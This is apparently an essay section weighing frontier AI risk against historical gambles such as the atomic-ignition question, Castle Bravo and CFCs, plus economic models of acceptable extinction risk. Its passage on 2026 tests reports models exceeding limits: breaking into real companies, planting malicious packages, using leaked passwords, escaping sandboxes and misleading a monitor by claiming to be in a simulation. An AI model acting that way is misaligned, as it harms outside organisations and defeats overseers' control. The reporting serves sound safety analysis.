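In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, asked whether its explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and igniting the air around them. The physicist Arthur Compton later described his horror at the idea. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

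A fusion fire can spread through air only if each patch of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Very hot air loses energy fast because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air around it. Three scientists from the bomb project set out the calculation in the 1946 Los Alamos report LA-602. According to its abstract, quoted by Inside Science, the losses outweigh the gains at every temperature.

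The scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. Even so, the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains, and the ratio fell that low only at temperatures far higher than the bombs they were considering could produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and rested on too few experiments.

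In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. The story is often repeated, but Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected it. In a 1991 interview, quoted by undefined314 on the website Physics Forums, he called ignition "incredibly impossible" and said that the calculations had settled the question. Bethe's account is more convincing because the calculation compares energy gained with energy lost and doesn't produce a probability, so it is hard to see where three in a million could have come from.

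The air could never have caught fire in the first atomic test, so the test was not a near miss. It is a better example of what Ćirković recommends, because the physicists examined a particular danger before they took the risk and got the answer right. They still couldn't rule out that they had overlooked something.

Nine years later, American bomb designers did overlook something. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about five or six megatons and got fifteen. According to FPRI (2015), an American think tank, the designers had dismissed a reaction involving one form of lithium as unimportant.

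That form, lithium-7, made up about 60% of the lithium in the bomb. According to Sitaker's *Lithium fission energy* (2016), the designers expected it to absorb a neutron and then do nothing for a second or more, by which time the explosion would be over. Instead, fast neutrons split it almost instantly, releasing tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and more neutrons.

Fallout from the Bravo test reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, about 160 km away. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died within seven months. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that Bravo also caused the most serious radiation exposures of the American testing programme in the Marshall Islands.

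Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of about two and a half, which is more than the smallest safety margin in the ignition report. That margin applied only to temperatures no bomb could reach, so the error doesn't mean the atmosphere was ever in danger. But it is a good reason not to take a very low calculated risk at face value. Suppose physicists calculate that a test has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the real risk in those cases averages 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the physicists are wrong.

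Near misses, like successes, are not a random sample. People remember the Castle Bravo test and forget the hundreds of nuclear tests that went as planned. Near misses can show how a disaster might have happened, but not how often to expect one.

### Does ignorance favour safety?

The record is so hard to interpret that it leaves us unsure what AI will do. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen's case for going ahead, Scott Alexander argues that this uncertainty is no reason to assume AI is safe. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody knows what is on board, but it would be very odd to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

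It doesn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts, and give each a 1% chance. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone could lower the estimated risk by adding more harmless ones to the list.

Alexander thinks a better argument is that things hardly ever kill humanity, so people should assume the risk is very low unless given a strong reason not to. An optimist might say that none of the hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and the predecessor died out every time.

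His count is rough, because some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones rather than lost out to them. But he is right that the optimist's number depends on first choosing which past events to compare AI to, and that Cowen hadn't argued for any particular choice.

Alexander is less convincing when he says that somebody with no information about a claim should give it a 50% chance. The starship can't have a 50% chance of attacking, a 50% chance of being empty and a 50% chance of wanting to trade. Laplace's rule has the same problem with the first invention, where it also gives 50%. Ignorance alone is no reason to expect either safety or disaster.

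Optimists have a better answer: societies learn. Most harmful inventions do their damage gradually, and people respond, whereas every draw from the urn is final. After the Cutter accident, regulators tightened the testing of vaccines. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, two years after Farman's team reported the ozone hole, and Crutzen expected the ozone layer to recover over a century or so. NASA Earth Observatory describes a simulation in which nobody acted, emissions kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

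On this view, the record is mainly evidence of how well people correct their mistakes, so it is relevant even to inventions that have little in common with earlier ones, and it justifies more confidence than Laplace's rule does.

However, the correction depended heavily on having time. Almost fifty years passed between the invention of CFCs and the first warning about them. Farman's colleagues had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the late 1950s, long before anyone had reason to expect a hole there. Crutzen called it "a close call" because the discovery might have come much later if they had given up. If the refrigerators had contained bromine, there would have been far less than fifty years to discover the danger.

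## Where does frontier AI resemble these cases, and where does it differ?

The time people have to correct a mistake depends on how fast a technology spreads and whether anyone can stop it. The table compares frontier AI with the four histories on these two features and four others.

| Feature | Industrialization | Vaccination | Nuclear power | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
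| Did people know of the risk beforehand? | Hardly | Yes, and doctors had measured it | Yes, in broad terms | Not for well over a century | Yes, but nobody can measure it |
| How bad could the worst outcome be? | Poverty and early death for several generations | Deaths among patients and the people they infected | A large accident, leaking waste or more nuclear weapons | Severe warming for centuries | Human extinction, according to many researchers |
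| Could people try it on a small scale and stop? | They could try it, but nobody could stop it | Yes | Yes, except for the waste | They could stop burning fuel, but not take back the gas | Partly |
| How fast did it spread? | Over several generations | Within years, though eradication took far longer | Over about thirty years | Over two centuries | Within a few years |
| Who decided? | Mill owners, and a Parliament few people could elect | Patients and parents, and sometimes people with power over them | Governments and power companies | Everyone who bought fuel, and later governments | A few companies, with some government oversight |
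| Did the people at risk stand to gain? | Often only their descendants did | Usually | Yes at first, but less as time passes | Early users did, but many later victims gained little | Yes, if it goes well |

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that AI is like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will probably change the world over decades, as electricity and the Internet did, and that people can stay in control of it by fairly ordinary means. By "normal" they don't mean that the change will be small, since they count electricity as a normal technology.

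Their argument depends on the difference between inventing AI methods and using them. Researchers may find a better method in months, but companies then have to build products with it, and organizations have to change how they work. The first factory owners to buy electric motors often put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, once owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

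Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the infection yet.

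Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of a runaway AI in a similar way. In one thought experiment, a powerful AI system is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give so much power to a system that hadn't handled smaller jobs well, and a system that took orders so literally would have failed at those jobs.

If this view is right, the four histories are useful guides. The transition to AI would bring hardships much like those of industrialization, and people could recover from most of AI's harms. But the outcome would depend on somebody building safeguards in time, the equivalent of sewers in industrial cities.

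AI is already spreading faster than steam did. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which came out of an international meeting on AI safety, reports that revenues from frontier models grew more than fivefold in a year. British coal output took about sixty years to grow fivefold at its average rate between 1775 and 1865. Revenue exaggerates the difference, because AI revenue started low and companies can pay for AI long before they reorganize around it. Trying a tool is also a long way from depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding, now out of date, that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

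Slow adoption protects people only from harm that comes from widespread use. It doesn't help if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened several times in 2026.

### Successors to humanity

The boldest version of the argument is that every major technology has destroyed some people's way of life, and that AI minds could carry on what matters even if humans died out. Its defenders also expect AI to produce most economic growth soon, so they compare pausing it now to pausing electricity in 1880.

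Whole peoples have lost everything to some earlier innovations, though others, such as vaccination, destroyed no society. People who had lost their language, their gods and their children would have taken no comfort from farmers thriving in the next valley. But the spread of farming did not end the human line. Many Europeans today have some ancestors among the hunter-gatherers whom farmers displaced, whereas human extinction caused by AI would leave no descendants at all.

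The claim about successors is harder to defend. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, a galaxy full of them could make discoveries and exchange what look like kindnesses without anyone there to enjoy it. Nobody can prove that other people are conscious either, but they have the same kind of brain and evolutionary history as we do, which is a good reason to think they feel what we feel. That reason doesn't apply to software.

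Even conscious successors might not care about anything worth carrying on. A civilization that endlessly repeated a pointless calculation would be humanity's successor just as much as one of happy explorers. Farmers still loved their children and mourned their dead, as hunter-gatherers had. An AI system's aims, by contrast, depend on how people train it, and developers can't yet reliably control the result.

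Killing the people alive now to make room for AI successors would be wrong even if the successors turned out to be happy and admirable, just as it was wrong to massacre hunter-gatherers even if the killers' descendants went on to build hospitals. Most optimists hope that humans and AI systems will live together peacefully. If that is possible, people don't have to risk extinction to create digital minds and can wait until they know how to do it safely.

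The successors' approval would not settle the matter either. A company can train an AI system to say it is glad to have been created, so the system's gladness would be even more suspect than the old clown's.

Optimists can compare caring most about humans to a hunter-gatherer caring only about the band. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks digital minds could never matter. But people can put humans first without believing that, just as a father who pulls his own daughter out of a river first doesn't think the other children are worthless. Few people would blame a band for resisting its replacement, either.

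The comparison with electricity is also weaker than it looks. If companies stopped training more powerful models, they could still find new uses for the ones they had. Similarly, a limit on new power stations in 1880 would have slowed the spread of electric light but left existing lamps working.

### What researchers say about the danger

Many AI developers have described the danger of their own technology, whereas someone who bought a steam engine in 1800 had no idea that it might harm later generations. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, puts the chance of doom at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, puts it at 10–25%. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Alex Turner, formerly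 of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, October 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone still higher, at about 50%, and called for a pause now. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects researchers' continuing disagreement about the most basic questions and his doubt that they will settle them before it is too late to change course. Disagreement alone justifies neither 50% nor 1%, but Irving has worked on the problem for almost a decade, so his figure is at least an informed judgement.

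People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, and a company that says its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful it is. Surveys reach a wider range of experts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. For the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways it could happen, so respondents can't have had firm numbers in mind.

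In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Many had therefore formed a view on these risks without knowing one of the main arguments for concern.

Professional forecasters are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%. Superforecasters earned that record on questions that resolve within a few years, so they may be less accurate on this one. Even their estimate is high compared with the risks considered in earlier gambles. In the doubtful story about the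 first atomic bomb, Arthur Compton would have stopped the project at a risk of three in a million, and 0.38% is more than 1,200 times that.

The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere could calculate whether it would happen. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why nobody can do the same for an AI system far more capable than people. Any route to disaster that people can describe in detail is one they could find without superhuman intelligence, and such a system might find others. Sceptics can fairly object that this argument makes the danger impossible to disprove. The argument is a reason to be uncertain about the risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

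Nielsen also quotes an early version of the argument from past gambles. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed able to come through them "after varying amounts of trouble". But he added that technology was now affecting the whole earth, so people could no longer absorb its effects by spreading into new territory. Nielsen agrees that people have coped surprisingly well so far, but he fears that AI will speed up the invention of weapons that a small group could use. He also points out that a perfectly obedient system would still be dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult.

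### Tests that reached real companies

Boylston learned how dangerous inoculation was by counting his patients' outcomes. AI companies also test their models before release, but in 2026 several of those tests harmed outsiders.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Each happened during an exercise in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no Internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

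In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 found a free email service, registered an account with a public software library and uploaded three versions of a malicious program. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic's researchers later reran parts of the episode with stronger clues that the Internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

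A second model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model stopped when it concluded that the account it had reached was unrelated to the exercise. That may have been luck, because it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns. A third model correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, partly because the company shared the fictional target's name.

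AISI had similar trouble in its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately given the model Internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Some observers blame the tests more than the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) concluded that companies had poor control over the places where they test models without the usual safeguards, and that frontier models were not escaping. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the Internet. It found no sign that the models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals of their own. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary engineering can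 keep AI under control.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reported in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An accidental Internet connection also doesn't explain why a model would attack a company it had identified as real.

Medical tests have harmed outsiders too, as when the shopkeepers' inoculated child gave smallpox to seventeen people. But doctors knew that inoculation could spread smallpox, while Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One of the four incidents took place in January, and the company found it only in August. In 1955, by contrast, Cutter's vaccine was off the market within about two weeks. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5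 case because it too accepted the model's written claims that nothing was real.

There are signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Other monitors, which can block a model while it is working, caught the behaviour reliably. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how well the figures predict behaviour on the real Internet.

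### Can anyone stop?

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause, which came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, early evidence that its next model might be good enough at hacking to reach the company's "Critical" threshold. That pause lasted two weeks.

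OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the second ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited Internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live Internet connection and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that an AI company can stop and correct a mistake. Nobody in Manchester could have shut down the steam engines for a fortnight while engineers investigated the smoke. But the pauses applied only to OpenAI, whereas in 1955 the American government suspended vaccination with every company's polio vaccine. OpenAI also paused only after models had got out. That was soon enough to respond to a break-in, but it would be too late if the result were a disaster that left nobody to respond.

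Many of the industry's leaders say they want to develop AI more slowly. In September Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others agreed, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *No one is prepared for the consequences* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist also thinks development needs to slow down. Altman told Shontell that he would be willing to disappoint investors if he had to pause or stop development.

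Agreeing that everyone should slow down is easier than going first. In an interview that Reed introduces, Irving said that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could be enough to slow AI down. He complained that the company heads want to act only if the others do. Their worry is reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But their condition makes their public statements weak evidence that anyone will stop.

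There may also be less time to act than there was with CFCs. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) describes a warning from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the need for real-world experiments to slow this down. Nielsen thinks AI will remove many such bottlenecks but that new ones will appear. If the warning is right, people might have only months to find and fix a dangerous flaw.

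OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that an equally rigorous case will be hard to make for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas reactor designers know how uranium behaves before they build.

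### Who decides and who gains

No single person or group could have decided whether Britain industrialized, but a handful of companies decide how fast to build frontier AI, so people today are much closer to having a real choice. This helps the argument from past gambles in one way, because people can use the past to inform that decision. It also makes those in charge more clearly responsible for the result.

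Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to a poll that the research centre AP-NORC published in October 2026. The companies therefore can't claim that the American public supports their pace, though this doesn't mean that Americans reject the technology. People in the rest of the world can't vote in American elections.

Governments have some influence over frontier AI, but they supervise it much less strictly than they did nuclear power, or than they have supervised vaccination since the Cutter accident. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that California requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control of a model, and that company heads signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in late September. As of early October, Congress had not passed a law on AI. Amodei has proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for aviation, with the power to block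 unsafe models.

AI is closer to vaccination than to nuclear waste or coal in who benefits, because people now alive would share in both the danger and any new medicines, though not equally. A 70-year-old with an incurable cancer has a great deal to gain from faster research, while her six-year-old grandson has many more years to lose. The companies' owners will profit before anyone knows the outcome. Unlike Boylston's patients, most of the people at risk have never agreed to it.

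### What Altman accepts

Altman came close to the argument from past gambles in an interview that Politico published on 4 October 2026. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening", such as major hacks, scams and other misuse, in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He would not restrict access to AI to prevent all of these, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with it. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, adds that Altman rejected the idea of one laboratory keeping the technology to itself and handing out the benefits.

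The remark angered many people. The AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that the public should suffer so that Altman could get rich, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" making the decision for everyone. But Altman told Politico that people should "accept risks that we understand" and not "the really catastrophic risk". *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he also ruled out "a serious loss of control to AI". In September he had told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable.

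Altman is therefore defending recoverable harm, which the four histories can best support. A year of bad hacks would resemble the Cutter accident: people would suffer, and the survivors could tighten the rules. He doesn't defend the boldest form of the argument, in which losing the human world is acceptable.

His position works only if developers can tell which risks are limited. Altman has said that a 10% chance of AI killing people by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not. Musk's and Amodei's estimates start at 10%, although neither has a date attached. Altman also says that no company has solved alignment, and in early September he warned that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Anthropic presumably thought it understood the risk of its January test, and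 it took seven months to discover that it did not.

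## Can a large enough gain justify risking everything later people would inherit?

Altman says that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, but economists who have calculated the tradeoff often disagree. Some find that people alive today should accept a surprisingly high chance of death if AI would make the survivors rich or long-lived. The acceptable chance can be much lower when the calculation also counts later generations.

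### What a tenfold gain is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) started from the value Americans seem to place on staying alive. A typical estimate for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

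On this scale, being dead is worth zero, and one unit is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar mattered only as much as the last dollar spent. A year of life at today's standard is worth six units, partly because the first dollars buy food and shelter and matter far more than the last few, which might buy a second streaming service.

Suppose that AI will either kill everyone at once or let everyone consume ten times as much, without changing how long they live. The gamble breaks even when:

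chance of death = 1 − (value of life now / value of life after success)

The value of life after success depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, known as logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A year of life is then worth 6 + ln(c) when people consume c times as much as today. A tenfold increase in consumption raises that value from 6 to 8.3, so the break-even chance of death is about 28%.

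If relative risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, and a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. A tenfold rise in consumption increases that value only from 6 to 6.9, so the gamble breaks even at about a 13% chance of losing everything.

| Consumption multiplied by | Break-even chance of death (logarithmic utility) | Break-even chance of death (relative risk aversion of 2) |
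|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% |
| 100 | 43% | 14% |
| 1 million | 70% | 14% |

With relative risk aversion of 2, the first doubling of consumption adds half a unit of utility, the next adds a quarter and the one after that an eighth. The total gain always stays below one unit, so a year of life that starts out worth six units can never be worth more than seven. Even unlimited wealth therefore can't justify more than a 1 in 7 (about 14%) chance of death. With logarithmic utility, where relative risk aversion is 1, every doubling adds the same 0.69 units, so a big enough fortune could justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing, and many economists prefer values of relative risk aversion above 1.

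The formula with a ceiling is also flawed, because it makes life worth nothing at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. More than half the world's people live on less than that, and very few of them would be indifferent between living and dying. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the point where such formulas reach zero as a subsistence threshold, but people do subsist below this one. A formula that is so wrong about the poor is not a reliable guide to how people ten times richer than Americans would feel. The 14% ceiling is therefore only a rough illustration of why wealth alone can't justify a very large risk.

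### Longer lives

In Jones's first model, people can run a powerful AI system for as long as they choose. Each year it makes them 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% chance of death then equals the gain from growing 10% richer. With logarithmic utility, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. With relative risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk.

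If the risk is 2% a year instead, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Nobody today could tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so the model is more useful for showing what matters to the decision than for making the decision.

In a second model, people run the risk only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking for each of three rewards.

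| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth a year | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth a year, and half as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With relative risk aversion of 2, unlimited wealth justifies a risk only half as large as the earlier 14%. This is because people would keep getting richer without AI, and on Jones's assumptions this ordinary growth would provide half of the possible gain.

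A cure for ageing gives optimists a much better argument for taking the risk than a tenfold rise in income does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model, from 100 years to 200. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does, and years of life are also what people stand to lose. On Jones's formula with relative risk aversion of 2, longer lives with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%. Like Bernoulli's calculation for inoculation, this weighs a chance of dying now against the years that survivors gain.

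However, Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but in the second, nine-tenths of humanity survive to have children and rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

### Fifty years against ten thousand

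Suppose humanity would otherwise last another T years, and AI would bring a lasting benefit, such as a cure for most diseases, d years sooner than it would have come anyway. If AI goes wrong, everyone dies now. Assuming that the population stays the same size and every year counts equally, the highest risk worth taking is:

break-even risk = (d / T) × (1 − value of a year without the benefit / value of a year with it)

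As long as life without the benefit is worth living, the second part of the formula is less than one, so the break-even risk is at most d/T. If success would bring the benefit forward by 50 years and failure would destroy the 10,000 years humanity otherwise had left, the break-even risk is at most 0.5%.

The break-even risk comes close to 0.5% only if life today is worth very little compared with life after the benefit arrives. For the tenfold rise in consumption with relative risk aversion of 2, the second part is 13%, and the break-even risk falls to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,500. Ten thousand years is also a modest guess, since a typical mammal species lasts around a million. The median AI researcher puts the danger at 5%, which is at least ten times too high to justify this gamble, though the superforecasters' 0.38% could be low enough if the benefit were great.

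The formula assumes that the benefit would eventually arrive without the gamble. If people had to take the risk now or do without the benefit forever, T would drop out of the calculation and the break-even risk would go back to 13% or 28%. Optimists therefore have a stronger case if they can show that the choice is now or never, which is hard while companies can still build the same AI systems ten years later.

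Jones got a similar result when he gave the future almost as much weight as the present. As the weights approach equality, the acceptable risk falls towards zero even if AI would bring unlimited wealth, because ordinary growth would eventually make later people nearly as well off. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Births stay constant in that version, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, which makes the benefit enormous. Jones also gives an example without endless growth, in which permanently doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a 50% risk. Both results assume that people would otherwise never get these longer lives. If medicine would provide them a century later anyway, the acceptable risk would again be far smaller.

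### Getting there sooner

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether speeding up progress is good even when it adds no risk. He imagines advancing every kind of progress by a year, so that science, wealth and moral standards all reach next year's level today. He judges the result by plotting how good life is in each year and measuring the area under the curve, a method he sets out more fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

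If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, then speeding up progress by a year is good, because people skip a year at today's standard and gain one at the much higher standard of the end. But if progress itself leads to the end, perhaps through a weapon that somebody will eventually invent, then the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year at today's standard and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album whose songs keep getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

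The argument from past gambles has a serious problem. Historians can show that steam, vaccines and electricity made later people's lives better, but that evidence covers only the years people have already lived through. It can't show whether the same inventions also brought the end of humanity closer, because lives can improve for a long time even while that risk grows.

Ord thinks speeding up progress is worthwhile on average if the last years would be ten times as good as the present ones and there is at least a 10% chance that the end date is fixed. He also thinks it may be good to speed up some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, even if it isn't good to speed up others.

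Ord's case differs from the 50-year gamble because faster progress brings the final disaster sooner without making it more likely. If AI were certain to be built and equally dangerous whenever that happened, waiting would mainly give people more years at today's standard of living. Delay is much more valuable if researchers use the time to make AI safer. With 10,000 years at stake, waiting 50 years is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

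### The dangers of waiting

Optimists reply that humanity may not have 10,000 years. Ord himself puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, but nuclear war or an engineered disease could be far more dangerous than asteroids. Suppose such threats have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a well-behaved AI system would remove them. Delaying that system by fifty years would then add almost five percentage points to the risk of extinction, and without it humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 years.

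This is a good argument against waiting forever, but it doesn't justify going ahead immediately. Suppose AI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone if companies built it now, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by one percentage point and adds only 0.1 points of risk from other dangers. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 22 years, after which another year no longer lowers the total risk. By then the AI risk is 1% and other dangers have added about 2%, for a total of roughly 3%, compared with 10% for going ahead at once.

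In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighed the same two dangers and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be worth taking for humanity as a whole. He also warned that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to take even bigger gambles, because they might miss the benefits if AI is delayed. An optimist who relies on this reply needs evidence for both risks, but the yearly risk from other threats is as hard to estimate as the risk from AI, and some of it may come from AI.

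### The people already here

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues from the interests of people alive today and deliberately leaves later generations for another time. He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

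Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone from then on had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The result depends heavily on AI curing ageing. If AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The result also depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. If they valued each year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formula would give a break-even risk of about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. He admits that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately.

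He then asks how long people should wait for AI to become safer. Every year of waiting means more deaths, but safety research lowers the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that maximize life expectancy, before discounting later years.

| Chance that AI kills everyone if launched now | Wait if the risk falls by 1% a year | Wait if it falls by 10% a year | Wait if it falls by 50% a year |
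|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, people should launch AI immediately, even at a 50% risk, if research is very slow. About 2.5% of them die each year, so during a wait, deaths would rise faster than the risk from AI fell. Waiting becomes worthwhile when research is faster, though a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

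Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach the necessary capability quickly and then perhaps pause before using it fully. He thinks they can learn most about safety from the finished system. He worries that a badly planned pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Given how models have behaved during testing, the plan also depends on developers being able to contain the finished system while they study it.

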